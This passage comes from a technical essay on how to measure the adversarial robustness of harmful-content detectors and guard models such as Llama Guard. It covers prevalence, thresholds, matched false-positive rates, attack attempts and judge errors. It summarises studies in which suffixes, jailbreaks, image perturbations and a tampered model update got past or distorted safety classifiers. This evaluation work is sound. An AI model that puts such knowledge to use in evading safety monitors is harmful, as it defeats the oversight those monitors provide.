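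This shift differs from the attack in the normal-margin model, which subtracts the same amount from every margin and so gives a line with slope 1 and a negative intercept. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in Miller and colleagues' simulation, a classifier with 95% accuracy would fall to 87.5%, and one with 60% would fall to 57%. The more accurate classifier loses a larger share of its accuracy (8% against 5%), whereas in the normal-margin model the less accurate one does. Testing many detectors on one test set could show which description fits a particular attack better.

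### Adversarial attacks do not follow the line

Miller and colleagues state that adversarial shifts don't follow a linear trend. Ordinary models usually have almost no robust accuracy, however high their clean accuracy, while several kinds of special training give a substantial amount. Their theory suggests this happens because an attacker who knows the models can move the data in the direction that affects them most instead of a random one, and models with equal clean accuracy can react very differently to that change.

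Results collected in *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) show how large the differences can be. The attack changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 images by no more than a fixed amount.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021), for noise and blur | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| Bai and colleagues (2023), for attacks | 95.2% | 69.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019), for attacks | 89.7% | 59.8% |
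| Gowal and colleagues (2021), for attacks | 88.7% | 66.2% |

The first two networks differ in accuracy by 1.4 points before the attack and by 68.5 after it. Leaving out the network that wasn't trained against attacks narrows the gap, but the last two still differ by more than six points after the attack, and the one with lower clean accuracy scores higher.

Mania and Sra's proof doesn't cover adaptive attacks either. It compares all models on one shifted test set, whereas an adaptive attack creates different altered items for each model. A fixed transformation comes closer to the conditions under which the lines hold because nobody chooses it for a particular detector. But the result for random noise shows that this doesn't guarantee a good fit.

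If researchers run an adaptive attack once and give the same altered items to every detector, the items may fool only the detector that the attack targeted. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attack-generated text suffixes pushed the scores of the targeted classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, to about 0.01, close to "safe". The same suffixes raised the average score of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, from 0.05 to 0.78, towards "unsafe". The test used only 22 adversarial texts, but it shows that altered texts that fool one detector can make another more likely to flag them.

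Selecting test items by one model's mistakes also bends the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on those items. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50's accuracy. A hate-speech test set built from posts that one detector missed could show a similar bend.

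### Robust accuracy as the predictor

Li and colleagues did find straight lines in tests with adversarial attacks, but between different quantities. They attacked 706 image classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks, on their original test data and on shifted data such as blurred images or photographs from another source. Robust accuracy on the original data predicted robust accuracy on the shifted data, with R² above 0.9 for most shifts. For CIFAR-10, averaged over four natural shifts, the fitted line was

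shifted robust accuracy = 0.64 × original robust accuracy − 6.3

with both accuracies in percent. A network with 60% robust accuracy on the original images would be expected to have about 32% on the shifted ones.

Clean accuracy doesn't appear in this equation. When Li and colleagues used clean accuracy on the original data to predict robust accuracy on the shifted data, they found no evident correlation for CIFAR-10 and only a weak one for ImageNet. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Miller and colleagues. Li and colleagues also call a model's height above their line "effective robustness", but their scores aren't comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, which are based on clean accuracy.

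The idea could still help with evaluating detectors of harmful content. If many detectors faced the same kind of attack on Wikipedia comments and on tweets, one could plot their robust accuracy on tweets against their robust accuracy on Wikipedia comments and fit a line. A detector well below the line would be less robust on tweets than its results on Wikipedia comments would predict.

However, the kind of attack would have to stay the same. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, robustness to the attack used in training predicted robustness to a stronger version of it very well (R² of 0.98), but hardly predicted robustness to an attack that distorts the geometry of the image (R² of 0.10). *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar problem for models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Robustness often transferred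 poorly between attacks that insert extra content and attacks that don't, and for the ranking models, robustness to one kind could be negatively correlated with robustness to the other.

### Models with different training data

Clean accuracy depends partly on how closely the test set resembles a model's training data, so the same models can look robust or fragile depending on the clean test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when the clean test set was ImageNet, while the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

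A model scores lower on a clean test set that differs from its training data. The line then predicts a lower shifted accuracy for that model, which makes the same observed shifted accuracy look better. If the clean test set consisted of Wikipedia comments, a toxicity detector trained on tweets could gain an advantage in this way over one trained on Wikipedia comments.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one clean test set for each kind of training data and to fit a plane instead of a line:

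log-odds of predicted accuracy = a₁ × log-odds of A₁ + a₂ × log-odds of A₂ + b

A₁ and A₂ are a model's accuracies on the two clean test sets. The reference models include some trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. The next table compares the two methods for models trained on ImageNet, YFCC or LAION, which is another collection of captioned images. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's subjects.

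| Result | ImageNet accuracy only | Two clean accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| R² on ImageNet-R, ImageNet and LAION models | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| Mean prediction error on ImageNet-R, same models | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Mean effective robustness, LAION models | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Mean effective robustness, YFCC models | +2.6 points | +0.8 points |

Adding a second predictor almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so models left out of the fit are a better test. For downloaded models trained on LAION, the mean prediction error fell from 22.6 points with one predictor to 2.6 with the plane, which uses two. For models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION and then trained further on ImageNet, it fell only from 3.6 to 3.3, and on sketches it rose from 4.8 to 7.5.

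Training on LAION can help even when effective robustness is zero. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models recognised renditions better than the ImageNet models did. Accuracy on the second clean test set predicts this advantage, which suggests that it comes from the training data rather than the training method.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what data every model was trained on. It therefore cannot be applied directly to guard models whose developers keep the training data private.

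The benefit of pre-training also depends on the shift. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted lines to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared them with 55 models pre-trained on other data. No pre-trained model was more than 1.8 points above the line on ImageNet-V2, but some were far above it on a set of sketches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps with unfamiliar kinds of input but doesn't correct biases in the data used for the final training. So a high score on one test set is weak evidence for a high score on another.

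### Applying the method to harmful content

Robustness tests of harmful-content detectors often report only the change in each detector's own results. For example, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) measures a moderation classifier's robustness as the difference between its average output on original texts and on paraphrases. This formula does not include clean accuracy, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

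To calculate effective robustness, researchers would need to run many detectors on each test set under one attack protocol, with the same items, labels, rule for success and limit on attempts. The reference detectors should have no special defence, and their clean accuracies should span those of the detectors being evaluated. Researchers would need to fit a separate line for each test set and type of attack. If the points didn't lie near a line or another smooth curve, there would be no reliable prediction to subtract.

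Existing studies usually test too few detectors to make this comparison. Among Chai and colleagues' single-model detectors, RoBERTa had an implied clean accuracy of about 93%, between those of XLNet and ALBERT, yet it scored higher than both under the known attacks. With only three detectors, we can't tell whether RoBERTa is unusually robust or whether detectors normally vary this much. Chai and colleagues had also trained all three against these kinds of attack, so a line fitted to their scores would describe defended detectors.

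Estimates of effective robustness are also less precise on smaller test sets. With 643 items, as in that study, the invented detector that fell from 90% to 72% would have an effective robustness of 5.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5 points, even if the line were known exactly and the attack corrected none of the detector's errors.

With enough detectors, one could fit a line for each test set, using recall instead of accuracy, to help interpret the losses of Kurita and colleagues' detector on Wikipedia comments and tweets. The lines would show whether other detectors with the same initial recall lost as much. If Kurita and colleagues' detector lay on the Wikipedia line but well below the tweet line, it would have a particular weakness on tweets. If it lay on both lines, its losses would be typical for each kind of content.

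Comparing the two lines is harder. Suppose both have slope 1 on the log-odds scale, with intercepts of −1.5 for one kind of content and −1.0 for the other (invented figures). At a clean accuracy of 80%, the predicted robust accuracies are 47% and 60%. The first kind of content seems harder to protect, but the detectors that score 80% may differ between the two kinds. If the first kind is easier to classify, the detectors that score 80% on it may be among the weakest available, while those that score 80% on the second may be among the best. Part of the gap in robust accuracy could then come from the quality of the detectors.

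## Class balance, decision thresholds and false alarms

A detector can catch the same fraction of harmful posts and flag the same fraction of harmless ones on two test sets, yet differ in clean accuracy because one set contains a larger share of harmful posts. Lowering the decision threshold makes the detector catch more harmful posts, altered or not, but also makes it flag more harmless ones.

### How prevalence changes accuracy and F1

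Write π for prevalence (the share of harmful items in the test set), r for recall and u for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that the detector flags). Accuracy is the average of the detector's success on the two classes, weighted by their size:

accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − u)

Suppose an attack cuts recall from 80% to 40%, and the false-positive rate stays at 5% because nobody alters the harmless posts. If half the posts are harmful, accuracy falls from 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 87.5% to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 67.5%. If a tenth are harmful, accuracy falls from 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 93.5% to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 89.5%. The absolute drop is the fall in recall multiplied by π, the share of posts that are harmful, so it is 20 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

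F1 is twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by that same number plus all false alarms and all misses. As shares of the test set, the items caught are πr, the misses π(1 − r) and the false alarms (1 − π)u. Dividing through by π gives

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + u(1 − π)/π)

| | 50% harmful | 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% → 40% | 80% → 40% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% → 67.5% | 93.5% → 89.5% |
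| F1 | 0.865 → 0.552 | 0.711 → 0.432 |
| Relative drop in recall | 50% | 50% |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| Relative drop in F1 | 36.2% | 39.2% |

On both sets, the attack makes the detector miss half of the harmful posts it used to catch. By accuracy, the set with fewer harmful posts looks more than five times as robust, but by F1 it looks slightly less robust. F1 depends less on prevalence here because it ignores the harmless posts that the detector correctly doesn't flag. As harmful posts become rarer, the false-alarm term u(1 − π)/π becomes much larger than the rest of F1's denominator. F1 then becomes nearly proportional to recall, and its relative drop approaches 50%.

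Real data sets differ this much in prevalence. Of the three that Chai and colleagues used, 44.39% of ETHOS is hate speech, 37.39% of PHEME is rumours, and only 11.59% of White Supremacist, a collection of forum posts, is hate speech. The same invented detector and attack would give these results:

| Data set | Accuracy | Relative drop in accuracy | Relative drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 88.3% → 70.6% | 20.1% | 36.3% |
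| PHEME | 89.4% → 74.4% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| White Supremacist | 93.3% → 88.6% | 5.0% | 38.8% |

On the White Supremacist test set, even an attack that hid every harmful post from the classifier would only lower its accuracy to 84.0%. A program that labels every post as harmless would score 88.4%.

Some test sets contain no harmless items, which raises F1. With π = 1 the false-alarm term disappears and F1 is 2r/(1 + r). A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate (invented figures) has an F1 of 94.7% on such a set, but 70.2% on a set that is 7% harmful. *RealGuard* (2026) lists the F1 of existing guard models on six sets of requests. Llama Guard 3 reached 99.5% on SimpleSafetyTests and 98.9% on HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests, but 54.0% on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot messages of which a small minority are toxic. Some of that gap must come from the missing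 harmless items, so the gap is poor evidence that ToxicChat's toxic messages are harder to recognise.

F1 can also understate a loss in robustness. Kim and colleagues added ten random words to each of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and the F1 of one version of their classifier fell from 92.2 to 78.1, a relative drop of 15%. AdvBench has no harmless items, so precision is 100% and F1 equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall. Recall therefore fell from about 86% to 64%, a relative drop of 25%. The drop in F1 is smaller because 2r/(1 + r) flattens as r approaches 100%.

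When a paper reports only accuracy, it can be hard to rule out class balance as the explanation for a difference between test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. Its overall accuracy of 85.3% implies that about a tenth of the prompts were new. Young suspects that public benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data. Accuracy always lies between recall and 1 − u, the share of harmless prompts correctly passed, so a change in prevalence alone could produce this fall only if one of those rates were at least 91.0% and the other at most 33.8%. That is unlikely for a useful detector. But the two accuracies don't show whether the model missed harmful new prompts or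 flagged harmless ones, and only the missed prompts help an attacker.

### Thresholds and the detector that flags everything

Recall depends on the threshold, but not on prevalence if the detector works equally well on the harmful items in each set. Suppose the scores of harmless posts follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful posts follow a normal curve with mean 2.5 and the same spread, and the attack lowers each of them by 1. At threshold t, the false-positive rate is Φ(−t), recall is Φ(2.5 − t), and recall under attack is Φ(1.5 − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z.

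| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Recall under attack | Relative drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 20% | 64% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 44% | 45% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 89% | 59% | 34% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 95% | 74% | 22% |
| None (flags everything) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every row uses the same detector and the same attack. Lowering the threshold raises both clean and robust recall and shrinks the relative drop between them. The only drawback is more false alarms, shown in the second column. The attack can only lower scores here, so the relative drop equals the attack success rate on harmful posts.

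A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero, since no alteration can get a harmful post past it. It also has perfect recall, whereas a detector that labels everything harmless has a recall of zero. F1 is little help on a balanced test set. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the proportion of posts that are harmful. When half the posts are harmful, this is 0.667, which is higher than the 0.552 that the working detector in the first example scored after the attack.

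This matters for comparing defences. If training on disguised insults makes a detector more likely to flag any text, its attack success rate will fall even if it has learned nothing about disguises. Moving down a row in the table would give the same improvement without any training.

### Recall at a matched false-positive rate

Evaluators can remove the effect of the threshold by fixing the false-positive rate. They choose an acceptable rate, say 1%, and set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of a collection of harmless items. They then measure recall on the harmful items at that threshold, before and after the attack.

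*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds for a guard model and two fine-tuned versions of it, D and H, on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It measured their recall on 105 requests that a language model had answered rather than refused.

| False-positive rate on WildChat | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
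| Original guard | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Version D | 47% | 81% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Version H | 60% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 96% | 97% |

Both fine-tuned versions beat the original at every false-positive rate. Their recall at 1% is higher than the original's at 10%, so a lower threshold can't explain their advantage. But whether D or H catches more requests depends on the rate. H catches about 14 more of the 105 requests at 0.1%, and D catches about five more at 2%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reports that the best model could also depend on the allowed false-positive rate in a different task, telling relevant changes to a prompt from irrelevant ones.

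Two classifiers with the same false-positive rate on one kind of harmless content can have different rates on another. With thresholds that gave D and H the same false-positive rate on WildChat, H flagged roughly half as many as D of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are worded to look dangerous. Matching the two on XSTest instead would have given H a lower threshold and therefore a higher recall than in the table.

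Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires many harmless items. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The models with at least four billion parameters raised no false alarms on 125 harmless queries, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends to 2.9%. Two detectors with no false alarms on this set could therefore have quite different rates in use. On a million harmless messages, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms, while 2.9% means 29,000.

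### One threshold for all test sets, or a new one for each

A company that runs a detector usually chooses one threshold and applies it to everything. An evaluator can likewise use one threshold for every test set, or adjust it for each set to keep the false-positive rate constant. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about which content is more robust.

Suppose the detector from the threshold example is set to a 5% false-positive rate on news comments, and both harmful and harmless tweets score 0.5 higher because they contain more slang (invented figures).

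| | False-positive rate | Recall | Recall under attack | Relative drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 5% | 80% | 44% | 45% |
| Tweets, same threshold | 13% | 91% | 64% | 30% |
| Tweets, threshold reset | 5% | 80% | 44% | 45% |

With one threshold for both kinds of text, the attack hides fewer of the tweets. This matters to the company and its users because the detector will catch more altered tweets but also flag more than twice as many harmless ones. Resetting the threshold shows that the detector separates harmful from harmless text equally well for both kinds, and that the attack reduces this separation equally.

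Testing at the fixed threshold therefore shows how many altered posts of each kind will get past the detector as it is now set. Testing at the reset threshold shows whether one kind of content is harder to protect when the detector is equally strict on both. A company can only achieve the reset result if it can recognise the kind of content in advance and has labelled harmless examples of it. The four recall values for Kurita and colleagues' detector on Wikipedia comments and tweets are not enough to fully answer either question, because they don't show how many harmless comments and tweets the detector flagged.

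Evaluators who reset the threshold should choose it using ordinary harmless items, then apply the same threshold to both clean and attacked harmful items. Resetting it again after the attack would measure how well the detector performs once its operator has noticed the attack and responded.

Another option is to report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the invented example, it would be the same for comments and tweets. But a detector in use has only one threshold, and an average over a whole test set can hide damage to one kind of content. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied detectors that kept the same thresholds when the underlying language model was updated. In one attack, someone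 tampers with the update to weaken detection of a single topic. Overall AUROC never fell by as much as 0.05, and the overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after an honest update in all 30 cases. Yet for one category of content, three of five runs met the paper's criteria for a successful hidden attack.

### Attacks that make harmless content look harmful

Some people may want harmless posts flagged, either to get another person's posts removed or to make moderators stop trusting the alarms. Recall can't measure the effect of such an attack because it is calculated only from harmful posts.

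*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) made small changes to harmless images so that guard models would label them unsafe. It defined the attack success rate as the share of harmless images flagged after the change. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, its own method succeeded on 77% to 99% of images, depending on the data set, the size of the change and the wording of the prompt. The model flagged none of the images beforehand, so this rate is the false-positive rate under attack and can't be compared with the success rate of an attack that hides harmful images.

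Many studies attack both classes and report one combined score. Chai and colleagues give after-attack accuracy and recall for their single-model rumour detectors, but their recall appears to be the average for rumours and non-rumours. If it were for rumours alone, XLNet's published precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 81.4%, not the reported 75.8%. Taking it as an average gives two equations for the share of rumours flagged, r, and the share of non-rumours left alone, s:

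0.374r + 0.626s = accuracy

(r + s)/2 = reported recall

The solutions below assume that the test set has the same share of rumours as the whole data set. They reproduce the published precision to within 0.1 points.

| Detector | Attacks | After-attack accuracy | Rumours flagged | Non-rumours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | Known | 75.8% | 76.6% | 24.7% |
| ALBERT | Known | 77.3% | 65.7% | 15.7% |
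| XLNet | New | 68.8% | 66.2% | 29.7% |
| ALBERT | New | 66.4% | 53.0% | 25.6% |

The known attacks must have turned some non-rumours into false alarms. XLNet flagged 24.7% of non-rumours under these attacks. If it had flagged the same share before them, its clean accuracy could not have exceeded 84.5%, even with perfect recall, but its implied clean accuracy was about 88%.

Under the known attacks, ALBERT detected a smaller share of the altered rumours than XLNet, by 11 percentage points, but it was more accurate overall because its false-alarm rate was nine points lower and non-rumours make up 63% of the data. If each detector's two rates stayed the same, ALBERT would be more accurate only while rumours made up less than about 45% of the tweets. XLNet would be the better choice for a platform that mainly wants to catch disguised rumours and can tolerate the extra false alarms. The table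 doesn't show which detector would catch more rumours at the same false-alarm rate.

### Measuring changes in the score

Some measures depend on how far the detector's score moves, whether or not the label changes. Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, propose the robust ratio for detectors of deepfakes (images and videos faked by software). The robust ratio is the share of items for which no alteration up to a chosen size can change the detector's output probability by more than a bound b.

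They tested three detectors on 7,680 images of faces, half of them real, and on 30 short videos, using three standard attacks. Robust accuracy was similar for all three detectors under each attack, but the robust ratio differed between detectors and depended on the bound, which they varied from 0 to 0.2. Two detectors can make the same number of errors even though an attack moves one detector's scores much more than the other's. A slightly stronger attack might push the less stable scores over the threshold.

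The robust ratio still doesn't replace accuracy or recall. Its formula doesn't use the correct labels, so a detector that gives every image a score of 0.99 has a perfect robust ratio. A push towards the threshold also counts the same as a push away from it. The ratio also depends on how the detector spreads its scores between 0 and 1. In an invented example, an attack lowers an image's score from 0.55 to 0.45, a change of 0.10. If the developer makes the detector's scores more extreme by raising the odds p/(1 − p) to the fourth power, these scores become 0.69 and 0.31, a change of 0.38. This rescaling doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, but the image no longer passes at a bound of 0.2.

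The measure is more informative when combined with margins. The share of items that count as robust at bound b and have a margin larger than b is a lower limit on robust accuracy. This holds only if b covers every allowed alteration, but experiments like those of Lyu and colleagues check only the alterations their attacks find.

### Recomputed results for guard models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested specialized detectors and general-purpose language models that they asked whether a prompt was harmful. They report recall on direct harmful requests, recall on jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safeguards) and a false-positive rate. The two recall columns in their main table appear to be swapped. The column headed "Adversarial" gives 66.5% for the detector Lakera, which is its average on direct requests in a second table, and the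 other systems match in the same way. With the columns exchanged, six of the eleven systems compare as follows:

| System | Recall, direct | Recall, jailbreaks | False-positive rate | Relative drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | −0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | −14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 26% |
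| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 8% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | −39,850% |

The ranking depends on which score is used. LLM Guard is by far the most robust by relative drop, because it caught almost no direct requests and so its recall had almost no room to fall. It ranks third of these six by recall on jailbreaks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first. GPT-4 has the best combination of high recall on both kinds of request and few false alarms.

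Accuracy also depends on prevalence, the share of prompts that are harmful. Suppose all the harmful prompts are jailbreaks and the harmless ones are ordinary, with the false-positive rates in the table. If half the prompts are harmful, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more accurate than DeepSeek V3, at 91.7% to 79.9%. If a tenth are harmful, DeepSeek V3 is more accurate, at 95.4% to 93.4%, because it raises so few false alarms. LLM Guard would then have the highest accuracy of the six, at 98.0%, despite missing 99.8% of direct harmful requests.

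The table gives LLM Guard a false-positive rate of zero, but this probably covers only ordinary harmless prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues write that LLM Guard raised many false alarms, especially under adversarial conditions. They explain that such systems flag text that resembles a known jailbreak, whatever it asks for. To detect these false alarms, an evaluator has to disguise harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

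A language model that answers only "harmful" or "not harmful" has no threshold to adjust, but its false-positive rate can be raised to match another model's by flagging some of the prompts it passed at random. If GPT-4 also flagged a random 4.8% of the prompts it had passed, its false-positive rate would rise to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 6.2%, and its recall would be about 87% on both direct requests and jailbreaks. Claude would still lead by about 2 points on jailbreaks, and GPT-4 by about 9 on direct requests. Both gaps are within the published margins of error, so these data don't establish which model is better at the matched rate. Comparing GPT-4 with NeMo doesn't require this adjustment, because GPT-4 had fewer false alarms and higher recall on both kinds of request, although its lead on direct requests was only 0.4 points.

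These models are now old, and a larger successor to the benchmark gives different results. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems. Its set of ordinary requests contains 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so about 79% are harmful. For the jailbreak set, Waibl and colleagues altered 620 harmful and 100 harmless prompts (about 86% harmful) with the same techniques, so they could measure false alarms under attack too. A detector that flags everything would be about 7 points more accurate on the jailbreak set, so it matters that the paper reports recall and false-positive rates separately.

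On ordinary requests and responses, the best specialized detectors and the best general-purpose models both caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, at comparably low false-positive rates. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had higher median recall on three of the four data sets, and a lower median false-positive rate. A tendency to flag more content would have raised both recall and the false-positive rate, so it can't explain their advantage.

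## Matching test items, attack effort and success criteria

Two detectors can have the same false-positive rate and still be tested under different conditions. One study may allow a single altered version of each post, while another keeps altering the post until the detector misses it. Studies also differ in which posts they attack and what they count as a success. Correcting for clean accuracy can't remove these differences, so evaluators have to match these conditions first.

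### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat an attack success rate measured on a sample as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on the goal distribution (what attackers want and how often they want it), the conditions (what they know, what they may change and how much effort they can spend) and the success criterion (which outcomes count).

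Chouldechova and colleagues study attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests. Attackers of a detector want something else, but the same framework applies:

| | Attack on a language model | Attack on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distribution | Harmful requests | Harmful posts that someone wants to publish |
| Conditions | Access to the model, number of tries | Access to the detector, number of tries, size of the alteration |
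| Success criterion | The answer complies with the request | The detector misses the post, and the post is still harmful |

Two success rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. To illustrate the first condition, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

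Comparisons between kinds of content often fail because the attack requests are not equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current tests offer no principled way to match the difficulty of requests across categories of harm. A model may appear more vulnerable in one category only because the requests in that category were easier to get past the safeguards. If the requests in each category are a sample of what users actually send, the comparison soundly shows which kind of harm gets through more often in use, but not which kind is inherently harder to stop.

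Some requests may not belong in the test. A published study reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the "political activities" category. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten of the study's requests in that category and found only one where complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

### Number of attempts

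If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, but 392 tries succeed at least once 98% of the time.

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, reported success rates of 0.31 and 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first rate was based on a single answer per request. For the second, the researchers had generated 392 answers per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The gap therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective.

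Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any attack method. They sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, a judge model counted at least one answer as a success. The original study had reported 31% for a single unaltered try and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, which had about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone could account for most of the best method's apparent advantage.

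A detector usually gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker has to alter the post for each new try. The number of tries varies widely between studies. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people needed 10.9 queries on average to change a classifier's label, while some attack programs needed thousands. Most of the attacks on hate-speech detectors in *HateBench* (2025) took more than 100 queries per text. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) notes that text classification has no established protocol for the number of queries, and sets no limit in its own tests.

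The limit also affects comparisons between test sets. Suppose each independent try has a 2% chance of succeeding on every item in an easy set and a 5% chance on every item in a hard one (invented figures).

| Tries per item | Easy set | Hard set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 18.3% | 40.1% | 21.8 points |
| 100 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 12.7 points |

An average success rate isn't enough to convert published results to the same number of tries, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread across items. A single-try rate of 20% rises to 89% after ten tries if every item has a 20% chance of success on each try, but it stays at 20% if the attack always succeeds on a fifth of the items and never on the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect with Llama 2 13B Chat. The single-try rate stayed near 20% under most of the generation settings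 they tried, but under some of these settings the successes were spread over more requests, and the rate for 49 tries was much higher. For a fair comparison, evaluators have to run both tests with the same limit on tries or save the result of every try.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy for all alteration sizes instead of using a single size limit. A similar curve for the number of tries would show whether one detector is better at every limit or only at some.

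When a study uses several attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting an item as robust only if it withstands every attack, and comparing defences only if they face attackers with the same abilities. This prevents two research teams from each citing the attack that their own defence handles better. But a longer list of attacks gives the attacker more tries, so the scores being compared must also use the same list. In Raina and Gales's tests on film reviews, four attacks together overturned far more labels than any one of them alone.

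### Errors by the judge

Someone has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another model, called a judge. Let a be the true success rate. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (its true-positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes (its false-positive rate). Real successes make up a share a of all attacks and failures a share 1 − a, so the expected measured rate is

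E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's error rates in the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
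| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Using the same judge for both systems is therefore not enough, even if it is equally accurate on both. If its two error rates are known for each system, solving the formula for a recovers the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a sample of each system's answers, including those the judge labeled harmless.

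Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels for 6,642 answers that language models gave under attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. This doesn't mean that they are as poor on all answers, because people labelled only answers that a fifth automatic judge had already flagged. That filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside this number, but it seems to have swapped the two percentages.)

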